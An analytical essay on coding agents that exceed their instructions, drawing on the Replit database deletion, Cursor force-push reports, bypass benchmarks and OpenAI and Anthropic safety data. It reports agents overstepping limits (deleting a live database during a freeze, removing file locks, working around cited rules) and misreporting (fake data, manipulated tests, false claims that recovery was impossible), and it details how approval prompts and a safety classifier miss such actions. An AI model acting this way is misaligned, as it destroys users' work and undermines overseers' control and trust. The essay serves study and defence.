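Deleted tests and unwanted pushes look like small examples of a problem the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised in 1960. He warned that if we use a machine we can't effectively interfere with, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes him and repeats a textbook example, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

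The usual argument from such examples goes like this:

1. Instructions leave out most of what people want.
2. A capable agent finds ways to satisfy the words of an instruction without giving people what they want.
3. So the more capable agents become, the better people's specifications need to be.

The coding cases support parts of this argument, but they also include agents that broke instructions that were perfectly clear.

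### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Instructions leave out most of what people want. Someone who asks an agent to "fix the discount function" also wants the other functions, the colleague's branch and the backups left alone, but nobody could list everything that should stay as it is.

Economists have studied the same gap in agreements between people. A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation, and in practice all contracts are. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* draws on work by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield to connect this with AI. People write incomplete contracts because they make errors, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking of every case takes too long. AI designers also make errors, find some of what people value hard to measure, and have limited engineering time.

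Contracts between people mostly work even when they leave things out, because law and custom supply the missing terms. Suppose a shopkeeper hires a decorator to paint the shop, and the contract doesn't mention the stock. If the decorator threw the stock away to reach the walls, the omission would be no defence, because any court would find an implied term protecting the stock. Nearly all decorators would already know not to throw it away.

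A coding agent needs implied terms too, and its training data presumably includes many of them. Leaving them out of the instructions therefore does damage only when the agent fills the gap badly. That weakens the argument's conclusion, since an agent that got better at filling gaps could work from less detailed instructions.

Current agents fill some gaps in their instructions badly. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off 100 real Claude Code sessions partway. A language model then wrote the user's next messages and the tools' output, while the model under test played the agent. In one scenario the user only asked questions, such as why something was slow. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, edited files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Some of these edits were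 trivial. A person who checked ten sessions from this scenario disagreed with the automated judge on three, all of them edits to comments or notes.

In another scenario, the agent had to change a file and found that it was read-only. All three models bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. A cautious colleague might have wondered who had locked the file and why, but a file can also be read-only by accident. In one session, Terra found that someone had set a flag that prevents changes to the file. It removed the flag, edited the file and continued for another sixty messages without telling the user.

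### Do agents satisfy the words?

Deleting a failing test fits the second premise well, because the agent produces the clean report that the user literally asked for. An unwanted push to main doesn't fit, because nobody asked for it and the agent could usually have satisfied the request just as well with a separate branch.

The premise fits even less well when the agent breaks a written rule. An agent that pushes after reading "ask before you push" hasn't found a loophole in the wording. At most, it has followed one instruction by violating another, and the premise doesn't predict which one it will violate.

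### Four diagnoses

The cases have at least four possible explanations, which lead to different predictions about what happens when a user states a rule.

**The request was incomplete.** Users assume boundaries that the agent has no way of knowing about. On this view, the agent was trying to do what it was asked and would have respected the boundary if the user had stated it. The best evidence is the experiment in which stating the scope in the prompt ended GLM-4.6's overeager runs.

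**Training rewarded the wrong thing.** Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behaviour raises the score, and getting past obstacles usually raises it. A model trained this way may treat a user's safeguard like any other obstacle. If so, the habit should appear across many users and wordings of the instructions, and it should differ between differently trained models, even in the same harness.

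**The model had the information but didn't act on it.** Some agents write down the rule, or the likely harm, and then go ahead anyway. More information wouldn't help in these cases, but a clear ranking of priorities might, as it apparently did in Jesse's project.

**The surrounding system allowed one command to do the damage.** People also type wrong commands, and well-run companies plan for this. On this view, the important fault is that a single command could reach live data or a public website, so the damage should depend mainly on what the agent had access to. The harness may also affect the agent's behaviour, since Sonnet 4.6 was overeager far more often in Claude Code than in OpenHands.

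| Diagnosis | If the user states the rule | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request | Violations almost stop | Frequent violations of a clear rule that is in the prompt |
| Wrong training reward | Violations continue in some models more than others | Differently trained models behave alike |
| Information without weight | The agent refers to the rule and breaks it anyway | Violations occur only when the rule has dropped out of the prompt |
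| Permissive system | The agent may still try, and the damage depends on its access | The same damage occurs after somebody removes the access |

The diagnoses can all be true of one incident. A bad reward in training could make a model disregard a rule, and a permissive system then lets the resulting command cause a loss.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs a website where an agent builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying it and posting about the experience. He had spent nine days getting the agent to build an application around a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Stack reports that the agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

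By the eighth day, before the deletion, Lemkin was already complaining of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. He later said that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. it-daily's *Thousands of data records deleted* adds that it had produced false reports and manipulated unit tests.

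Lemkin then declared a "code and action freeze". His written directive was "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The project's instruction file also required the agent to show every proposed change before making it, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*.

On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted the live database, with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. In the screenshots he posted, the agent wrote that the database had appeared empty, that it had panicked, and that it had run this command without permission:

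```
npm run db:push
```

In many web projects, a script with this name changes a database's structure to match the definitions in the code. Some of those changes delete existing data.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. It claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, according to Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says*. This was false. Mezha reports that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, worked. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, and suggests that the agent may have made up its answer or been unaware of the recovery options. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described the rollback function as covering databases.

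Lemkin was already complaining about fake data the day before he found the deletion, so at least some of it was probably not invented to cover up the deletion, although many accounts describe it that way. According to Slashdot's summary, the fake data covered up bugs.

Most of the story comes from Lemkin's posts, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) attributes it to him. The Stack notes that he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and considers "production" too grand a word for a quickly built test project. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central fact, that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. He called this "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data* (2025).

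An incomplete request explains very little here, because Lemkin had said at least twice that no changes were allowed, and that included changes to the database. The agent may also have falsely believed that the database was empty. If so, it expected to destroy nothing, but running the script would still have broken the freeze.

The system diagnosis fits best, because an agent doing development work could write to the live database, and Lemkin complained that the platform had no way to enforce a freeze. Masad accepted much of this in his response. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically and started work on a mode in which the agent can only discuss and plan.

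That explains why the command did so much damage, but not why the agent ran it. The published screenshots show the agent quoting the rule after the deletion, when Lemkin was questioning it. They don't show whether the agent overlooked the rule when it ran the command or decided to ignore it.

### Written rules in Cursor

Users of Cursor report smaller breaches of the same kind. In *Cursor agent force-pushed despite explicit "ask for permission" rules*, the developer xinbenlv describes a rule requiring the agent to ask before any Git operation. The developer asked it to restack some branches (rebase a series of branches that build on one another) and resolve any conflicts. The agent resolved the conflict correctly, then ran `git push --force-with-lease --no-verify` without asking. The `--no-verify` option skips the checks a project runs before a push.

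When challenged, the agent replied that a force-push is expected after a rebase. That is a fair reading of an ordinary request and a good guess at what this developer wanted done. But the developer had already set a rule reserving the decision for themselves, and writes that the agent's reason is "exactly why I want to be asked first".

The other case is a bug report, *Agent commits on its own without my express instruction*. Its writer had a rule that the agent must never commit without authorisation, with each authorisation covering one commit. The agent committed unfinished work anyway by amending the previous commit, which was on main and already deployed.

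The writer says, without giving counts, that the problem used to be very rare and had become constant over the previous two or three weeks. If the rule and the writer's habits stayed the same, incomplete instructions can't explain the increase, but a change in the model or the harness could. The writer had seen the problem with several Claude models and remembered it with Grok Code, so one company's training is unlikely to be the whole cause.

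### Experiments with stated limits

These reports seem to contradict the experiments in which stating the limits worked. Besides the scope statement, there was the strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* that almost stopped GPT-5 from cheating on contest problems. Lim and Neo provide a closer comparison, because they delivered their rule in the way a CLAUDE.md file would. They repeated the 100 sessions with the read-only file and added an instruction not to edit such files or change their permissions:

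| Model | Sessions with a bypass, no rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87–94 of 100 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87–94 of 100 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 87–94 of 100 | 13 |

Terra and DeepSeek behaved almost exactly as the incomplete-request diagnosis predicts. They had treated the lock as a fault to repair, and one written sentence corrected that.

Kimi K3's 13 sessions contain at least two kinds of failure. In one session, the agent called the rule "a hard constraint", wrote that it needed to work around the rule, and tried several ways to do so with Git. It clearly knew the rule but didn't give it enough weight, since it referred to the rule before acting. In another session, it changed the file's permissions as soon as the edit failed, then reread the rule, left the file's contents alone and put its code elsewhere. This looks more like a lapse that the agent partly corrected.

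A test of 100 sessions can also miss rare violations. If agents broke a rule in 1% of sessions, 100 sessions would still have about a 37% chance of containing no violations (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the rule applied in 100,000 sessions a day, that same rate would produce about 1,000 violations a day. Those violations could account for all of the few complaints on a forum, since users whose agents obeyed the rule have nothing to report, so the anecdotes and the experiments can both be accurate.

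The conditions differ too. The tested models handled at most three exchanges after the cut. A real session can be much longer, and the harness may have compacted the conversation. The Cursor user had also authorised earlier commits, which may have made another commit look routine.

A harder test is whether an agent follows a rule that prevents it from reaching its goal. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 security tasks in which the agent can reach the stated goal only by breaking a stated limit. In one, the agent has to retrieve a code from a support ticket without changing the ticket's owner, but it can read the code only after changing the owner. An agent that obeys has to stop and leave the task unfinished.

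Eight models broke the limits in an estimated 13 to 66% of runs. Between 4.4 and 32.2% of runs were certain violations, because the model submitted the right answer, which it could not have reached within the limits. A language model acting as judge found the remaining violations, and an audit of its verdicts found only one kind of error, a tendency to flag too much. Caldwell and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for ordinary work, where there is usually a permitted way to do the task. In Lim and Neo's scenario, for example, the agent could put its code in another file.

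They also wrote each limit in two ways, once as a casual message and once as a formal document with headings for what was in and out of scope. Across all models, the format made no significant difference to the rate of violations. This suggests that stating a limit can help a great deal, but more formal wording may add nothing once the limit is clear.

These results also bear on the claim that better agents need better specifications. Without limits, Claude Opus 4.8 did 10 percentage points better on the tasks than Sonnet 4.6. When both models had the same limits, Opus also kept to them more often, by 35.6 points. Caldwell and colleagues call their model results provisional, and *ImpossibleBench* found roughly the opposite pattern, with more capable models generally cheating more. Capability alone therefore seems a poor guide to how much specification an agent needs.

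The evidence for the training diagnosis is more indirect. Terra, DeepSeek and Kimi K3 behaved differently under the same instructions, so something in the models must account for the difference. Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, has reported "excessive proactiveness" in the model and speculated that training on long tasks caused it. Lim and Neo's experiment doesn't vary the training, so it can't test that explanation. The Qwen Team's comparison of training with and without a monitor is better evidence that rewards can produce such habits, though it concerned shortcuts to a passing score.

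No single explanation covers all these cases. Missing information explains most of the bypasses by Terra and DeepSeek, but it can't explain Kimi K3's attempts to get around a rule it had just cited. It also can't explain the Replit deletion, where the limit was in writing and the agent's access made most of the harm possible.

### Assistance games

One response to incomplete instructions is to stop treating an instruction as the goal. In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot share one reward, but only the human knows what it is:

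reward at each step = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, and a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot. The parameter θ stands for what the human wants. The human observes θ at the start, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value, so everything the human does, including giving an instruction, is evidence about θ.

In this framework, "tidy this folder" would raise the probability that the user wants the junk files gone. It would be weak evidence about whether the user wants a credentials backup deleted, so the agent would remain unsure about that file and might gain by asking.

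The human and the robot both do better when the robot learns the human's preferences, represented by θ, so nobody has to program the robot to ask or tell the human to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.53, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.06. If the robot concluded that the human prefers paperclips and made 90 of them, they would be worth 47.7. By making one of each instead, the human gives up 0.06. But if the robot takes this as a sign of near-indifference and makes 50 of each, its output is worth 50. The human gains 2.24 overall from a choice that would be slightly wasteful if the robot weren't watching.

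A user who adds "and don't touch anything you're not sure about" is doing something similar with a few more seconds of typing.

The framework has limited practical use because solving the general problem takes a lot of computation, even though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that it is easier than it first appears. Researchers have recently looked for versions that a robot can solve while it runs. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. Asking a yes-or-no question about a push is close to such a step.

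The main branch also belongs to more than one person. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that acts for several people who want different things. They point out that known impossibility results about voting apply to this situation, and that people may misrepresent their preferences to steer the robot. The simpler difficulty for a coding agent is that a user's approval of a force-push isn't consent from the colleague whose commits it would remove.

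### When to ask

The decision to ask can be reduced to a short formula. Suppose an agent is considering an action that the user may or may not have consented to:

- p is the probability that the user consents
- b is the benefit if the user wants the action
- h is the cost if the user doesn't want it
- c is the cost of asking, including the interruption and the delay

If the user answers correctly and the agent obeys, the expected values are:

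act without asking = p·b − (1 − p)·h

ask first = p·b − c

do nothing = 0

The benefit is the same whether the agent acts or asks first, so it cancels out. Asking is better than acting when

(1 − p)·h > c

Asking must also be better than doing nothing, which requires p·b > c. Otherwise the action isn't worth a question.

The table uses invented figures for minutes of people's time, including 2 minutes for each question. The last column gives the confidence above which the agent should act without asking.

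| Action | h | p | (1 − p)·h | Decision | Act without asking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a scratch file | 5 | 95% | 0.25 | Act | 60% |
| Push to main, solo project | 20 | 95% | 1 | Act | 90% |
| Push to main, team project | 240 | 80% | 48 | Ask | 99.2% |
| Delete a production database | 60,000 | 95% | 3,000 | Ask | 99.997% |

The agent is equally sure that it has consent to delete the scratch file and to delete the database. It should delete the file without asking but ask before deleting the database, because an unwanted deletion of the database would do 12,000 times as much harm. It should skip the question only if it thinks the chance of a refusal is below one in 30,000.

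A late answer raises c. If the user is asleep and will answer in eight hours, c can be as high as 480 minutes. Under the formula, the agent should still wait before deleting the database, but it should now push to the team's main branch without waiting. It would be better to push to a separate branch and let the user merge it in the morning, but the formula misses this option because it compares only the options somebody has put into it.

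A question also prevents less harm if the user doesn't read it. Suppose users approve a share e of the actions they don't want. Asking is then worthwhile when (1 − p)·h·(1 − e) > c. If e is 90%, asking about the database is still justified, because it prevents an expected 300 minutes of harm and takes 2 minutes. Asking about the team's main branch is barely justified, because it prevents only 4.8 minutes of harm. Frequent questions about scratch files raise e through approval fatigue.

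A written rule such as "Never push without asking" lowers p, because the user has refused in advance, and raises h, because the user loses something even if the push turns out to be correct. The user xinbenlv, for example, lost control over destructive commands. An agent that estimated only whether a force-push was technically necessary would leave out that loss.

### The agent that is sure

The agent can only estimate p, and its estimate may be wrong. Suppose an agent puts the chance of consent to deleting the database at 99.999%, when users would really consent 95% of the time. It calculates an expected loss of 0.6 minutes, which is less than the 2 minutes a question takes, so it deletes the database. The real expected loss is 3,000 minutes. Underestimating h has the same effect. The PocketOS agent apparently mistook a live volume for part of a test system, so it had reason to expect little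 harm.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse this problem for a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or let a human decide. If the human always decides correctly, letting the human decide is never worse for the robot than its other options. With the two outcomes used here and free questions, the advantage of asking is

Δ = min(p·b, (1 − p)·h)

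Δ is positive whenever the robot has any doubt, so one reply to the objection is that even a very confident agent has a reason to ask. But Δ shrinks to zero as the doubt disappears, so any downside to asking will eventually outweigh it. The reply also assumes that the human decides well. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

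A stronger reply is that overconfidence is a fault in the agent, which developers can measure and reduce. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when humans make mistakes, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. The paper warns against building such systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

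It is hard to measure whether a coding agent's confidence about what its users want is well calibrated. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the utility of the robot's action as a random draw from a distribution that the robot and the human both know, but a coding agent has no such distribution for what its users want. A developer could compare the agent's confidence with how often users approve its requests, but users who approve nearly every prompt, often without much thought, would make almost any confident agent look well calibrated.

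A developer could also cap p. If the agent may never use a p above 99.9% for an irreversible action, it has to ask whenever h exceeds 2,000 minutes, even if its own estimate of p is higher. In the example, the agent would have had to ask about the database. The cap wouldn't help an agent that mistakes a live database for a scratch copy and sets h to 5 minutes. That agent needs to check what it is about to delete, which takes one more command and doesn't interrupt anybody.

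None of these replies helps with Kimi K3's attempts to work around a rule, because that agent had just written that it didn't have permission. In the formula, h is the harm to the user, and an agent asks only if that harm affects its choice. If training rewards completed tasks and never penalises unwanted side effects, the agent may learn to behave as though h were zero. If no user is there to answer during training and an unfinished task scores nothing, an agent that stops to ask gets no reward. An agent trained that way would go ahead even when it was almost certain that the user would refuse.

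## Which remedies address which fault

An agent that lacked a piece of information may need only one more sentence from its user. Clearer instructions don't help when an agent expects the user to refuse and goes ahead anyway. In that case, either its training has to change or something outside the agent has to stop the command.

### Incomplete requests

The easiest remedy is to write down the missing boundary. In Lim and Neo's experiment, one instruction about read-only files ended the bypasses by GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the user has to think of the boundary first, and short requests leave a lot unstated. OpenAI gives "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" as examples of simple instructions that can lead an agent to run commands that destroy data.

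An agent can expose a missing boundary by presenting a plan before it starts. If a user asks it to tidy a folder and the plan lists `.env.old` among the files to delete, the user can object to a deletion they would not have thought to forbid. People seem to examine plans more critically than single commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap is unrelated to safety, since a user may reject a plan only because they prefer a different design.

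A plan shows only what the agent expects to do. Karakun's agent would presumably have listed "write a unit test for the script", and the developer would have had no reason to object.

### Training that rewards restraint

If training scores only finished tasks, an agent isn't penalized for overwriting the user's work. OpenAI addressed this by changing the reward. Hidden tests and inoculation prompting don't address it, because they deal with tampering and its consequences.

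OpenAI's engineers had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. This can easily happen when a user corrects a line while the agent is working, and the agent finds a change it didn't make and restores its own version of the file. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the first attempt to train the models not to do this. During reinforcement learning, a second model played the user and made conflicting edits, and the agent earned a reward if it didn't revert them.

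OpenAI also built a test of whether models preserve the user's changes, with scores from 0 to 1. Five of its system cards give these results, including OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026):

| Model | Date of card | Score | What OpenAI had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | Comparison in November 2025 | 0.66 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | Comparison in November 2025 | 0.70 | |
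| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 0.75 | Added the simulated user |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0.88 | Added cautious instructions to Codex's command-line program |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Comparison in April 2026 | 0.86 | |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 | Added training in undoing only its own changes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 | Dropped the cautious instructions |
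| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 0.81 | Dropped the cautious instructions |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 0.73 | Dropped the cautious instructions |

The improvement held until GPT-5.5 and then partly disappeared. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 when OpenAI measured it again in July, a failure rate of 12%, compared with 17% for Sol. Luna, the smallest of the new models, scored about the same as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A difference of 0.02 between cards means little, since GPT-5.5's own score changed by that much.

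It is hard to tell how much of the rise came from training. The score went up by only 0.05 when OpenAI introduced the simulated user, and that comparison is between two different models. The biggest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with the model for which OpenAI also added cautious instructions, and the scores fell when it removed such instructions. The instructions may therefore account for much of the rise, but the cards contain no comparison of the same model with and without them. OpenAI also doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 still had them in the July comparison. If it did, Sol would have been at a disadvantage.

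thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomes the training but points out that a score of 88% still leaves 12% of destructive actions. That isn't the failure rate in daily use, because OpenAI deliberately plants changes that the agent might overwrite.

An agent can also get a perfect score by doing nothing, so for the GPT-5.6 models OpenAI added a second score that counts a run only if the agent preserves the user's work and completes the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. Sol overwrote more than GPT-5.5 but made up for this by completing the task in about 53% of the runs where it overwrote nothing, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5.

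A related test shows how narrow the training was at first. Suppose an agent has worked in a folder for a long time, the user has also changed things there, and the user now wants the agent's changes undone. The agent has to revert some edits and leave the others alone. OpenAI tested this on difficult, long sessions:

| Model | Undid exactly its own changes | Kept the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
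| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the original test and 0.08 on this one. It had apparently learned to leave the user's edits alone when building something, but not when asked to undo things. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.5 on this situation, and the score improved a great deal, but GPT-5.5 still failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of these difficult cases.

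Rewards of this kind train an agent to respect work it recognises as somebody else's. They wouldn't have stopped Sol from deleting the home directories in July, because the model apparently mistook them for its own temporary folder.

### Unpermitted acts: limits on access

A server can block direct pushes to main even if the agent thinks it has permission. A token without delete rights prevents deletions in the same way. These limits have to apply to the agent's own credentials, because an agent using an administrator's login can override the rules, as Meiklejohn's did.

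GitHub applies several of these limits to Copilot. The agent can make simple pushes to its one permitted branch, but it can't run `git push` or any other Git command itself, so it can't add a force option. Branch protection and required checks apply to it, and it can't mark its own pull request as ready for review. Each commit names Copilot as the author and the person who asked for the work as co-author. It also links to the session log, so a reviewer can see how a strange change came about.

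GitHub also lets people schedule Copilot to run automatically. GitHub attributes the resulting pull request to whoever set up the schedule and doesn't let that person approve it. Otherwise, a developer could get around the required-approval rule by having Copilot submit the work.

Review before merging is the main protection against deleted tests, because the tests are inside the project, where the agent needs write access. This protection depends on a reviewer noticing two missing lines in a long diff. GitHub's limits on pushes don't protect a database or anything else the agent can reach by another route.

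A token with limited permissions blocks some of those routes. PocketOS believed its token could only manage web domains, and a token with that limit would have prevented the deletion. But customers can restrict a token only as far as the supplier allows, which was part of Crane's complaint about Railway.

### Unpermitted acts: asking the user

Approval prompts leave the decision to the person whose permission is needed. They work only if that person reads them. Claude Code's users accept 93 to 97% of prompts, which has become the standard evidence that people don't read them.

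The acceptance rate alone can't prove this, because if one prompt in a hundred asked for something unwanted, a perfectly careful user would still accept 99%. Someone would have to plant dangerous requests to find out whether people notice them.

Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran in either case. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier. The published totals are enough to fill in a complete table:

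| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate would put *e*, the share of unwanted actions that users approve anyway, at 86% in the formula for when to ask. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

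Using both the classifier and human approval wouldn't have helped much. Together they caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so whatever made those commands hard for the classifier probably made them hard for people too. A person who saw only a few prompts a day might do better, but the study didn't test that.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers were also paid to work on an artificial project and had nothing of their own at stake. Someone whose company depends on a database would presumably read a command to delete it more carefully. The study is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands when they have many prompts to get through, but it doesn't show what careful reviewers would catch. In its earlier account of auto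 mode, Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for somebody who checks every action carefully.

Perhaps few people work that carefully. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off, and that 62% of users have either used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Without an automatic check, the agent's actions would often go unchecked for these users.

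### Unpermitted acts: an automatic check

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages, as Anthropic explains. The first gives a quick yes or no and blocks when in doubt. If it wants to block an action, the second stage looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff and on the 52 real overeager actions:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
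|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes auto mode bearable to use, but it also lets through more of the actions the classifier is meant to stop. Most of the misses the engineers examined happened because the classifier misjudged user consent. They tried to fix this by rewording its instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

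A rate based on 52 cases is very uncertain. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions. The usual measure of the uncertainty is the standard error:

√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.173 × 0.827 / 52) ≈ 0.052

A margin of roughly two standard errors on either side gives a range of 7 to 28%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 9 to 30%, so the classifier may miss anywhere from one overeager action in eleven to nearly one in three. It missed 11% in the tester study, which is within both ranges, so the two results don't show that it improved between the tests.

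The 52 actions also aren't a random sample. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. If the unnoticed actions are harder to recognise, the true miss rate is higher. The tester study has far more cases, but they are easier to recognise because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action often looks like sensible problem-solving.

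Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how harmful each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

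This comparison avoids artificial tasks, but its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the announcement doesn't give the share of all sessions that were flagged in each mode. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, auto mode would have had more serious harm per session. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work.

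Anthropic's examples of actions auto mode has stopped internally fit the definition of overeager behaviour well. Someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full control of the account. In another session, it tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of programs on a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. These examples show that the classifier can catch such actions, but we can't tell from them how often it does, because the company chose them.

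Simon Willison, the programmer who reproduced Sottiaux's statement about Codex, argued in March that a language model's check is non-deterministic, so the same command may pass one day and fail the next. He prefers a sandbox that limits files and network connections by fixed rules. In August, after Anthropic had published its figures, he accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also asked for more independent confirmation. He was mainly concerned with attacks by outsiders, but the tester study needs such confirmation just as much.

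He prefers to run agents where they can't access data or tools that could cause harm. This is sound for a production database, which most coding tasks don't need. It's harder to apply to the project itself, because a sandbox that lets the agent edit test files also lets it delete them.

Training and checks prevent some of the same errors. The developer site Tenten reports second-hand figures from OpenAI's own test of agents that operate a computer. Without auto review, Codex's automatic check, unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with GPT-6 Astra. With auto review, the figures were 4.3% and 1.8%. If these figures are right, the check removed about four fifths of Sol's unintended behaviour but only a quarter of Astra's. A better-trained model makes fewer errors for a check to catch, and those that remain may be harder to recognise.

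### Mistaken beliefs

A user or classifier can correct an agent's mistaken belief only with information that the agent lacked or ignored. Anthropic's classifier can lack that information because it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not their output. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation for security reasons.

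Anthropic has since filled part of the gap. It says the classifier now receives the repository's current status before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes, so it can distinguish a reset that loses nothing from one that wipes out a day's work. The classifier is also told whether the destination of a push is public or private. This directly addresses the cause of honest mistakes, but somebody has to anticipate and supply each kind of fact that might matter.

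Sandboxes and backups need no such foresight, because they work whatever the agent believes. The known cases differ a good deal in which limit would have helped:

| Case | Would have prevented or limited the loss | Would not have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Jesse's deleted tests | A careful review before merging | A sandbox, since the tests were inside the project |
| Karakun's emptied branches | Protection on main that the agent couldn't bypass | A backup of the website, which stayed up anyway |
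| PocketOS's database | A token that couldn't delete volumes; backups outside the volume | Branch protection |
| Home directories deleted by Codex | A sandbox limited to the project | Branch protection |
| Replit's database | No access to production from development | A written freeze, which the user had already declared |
| 48,218 files deleted through a link | A copy of the repository on another machine | A sandbox, if it included the live project |

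These are judgments about what each limit would have done if it had been in force and working.

In the Codex case the limit existed, but according to OpenAI most of the deletions happened after users had turned it off. People turn off limits for practical reasons. For example, an agent may need internet access to install a missing software library. OpenAI originally gave the cloud version of Codex no internet access, then made it optional after users said they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves.

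### What the remedies cost

Every remedy that interrupts the agent also interrupts legitimate work. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure it for each new capability. Required review is awkward for solo developers. If the repository requires an approval and the developer may not approve work they requested from Copilot, nobody is left to approve it.

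Asking too often is also a fault. OpenAI tests whether agents request confirmation when the task is already clear and no policy requires it, and treats this as a way of avoiding the task. Developers who penalise this in training need to be careful, since a model could also learn to ask less often when it should ask.

The main drawback of an automatic check is that it blocks legitimate work. In a session with 200 ordinary actions, the first stage alone, at its rate of 8.5%, would wrongly block 17, while both stages together would block about one. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route, so a wrong block normally leads to one more attempt. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude returns to asking the user.

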